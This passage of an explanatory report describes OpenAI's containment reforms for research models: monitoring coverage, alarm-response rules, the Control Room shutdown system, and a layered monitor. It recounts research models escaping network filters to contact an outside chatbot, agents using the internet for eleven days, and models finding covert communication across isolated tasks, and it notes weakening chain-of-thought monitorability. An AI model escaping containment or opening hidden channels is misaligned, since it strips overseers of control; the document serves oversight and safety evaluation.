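| Monitoring | Expanding, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has tools | Covers all internal uses with tools and all activity by the most capable research models |
| Response to an alarm | Staff paged at any hour for the most severe alerts | Also an automatic pause if a research model reaches the internet |
| Shutdown | Company-wide tools in development | A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order |
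| Internet access | Being reduced | No live access during training |

Control Room also stops the most capable research models if it becomes unavailable itself, so agents can't keep running by disabling it.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Once paged, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the work. The second rule is probably the more important reform. On June 27, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require proof that it was safe to continue.

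The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff can't quickly explain is supposed to interrupt an experiment. Managers who tire of the interruptions may want to loosen the rule.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered monitor. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews activity, then AI investigators and finally people.

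Models and their safeguards must also now pass a safety review before they move from research to employees, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. According to the paper, the company is still working toward a full safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Under the disclosure scheme from September, OpenAI is supposed to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex incidents can take longer.

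### Evidence that the reforms work

The best evidence so far comes from an escape on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

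Detection was much faster than in July, when agents used the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. The response was still poor. Staff were supposed to pause the work after 30 minutes but apparently went well past that, perhaps because they thought the automatic shutdown had succeeded. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The account of Control Room came later, so the failed shutdown doesn't show that the current system is unreliable.

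OpenAI has also used its own models to attack its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists communication across isolated tasks among the things the models found. So OpenAI still had unsanctioned channels to look for after the incident, although it is much better to discover one in a deliberate test than in an incident.

All of these results come from OpenAI. There seems to be no published outside test of its research monitoring or shutdown tools. OpenAI says outsiders test its most capable models and their protections against misuse before public release, but those tests wouldn't show whether someone paged at night would stop a training run.

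Monitoring chain of thought may also become less effective. The LessWrong forum post *astra is hard to monitor* includes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. According to the statement, if later models continue the trend, the developer would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehavior. It is therefore looking into alternatives, including monitoring activations.
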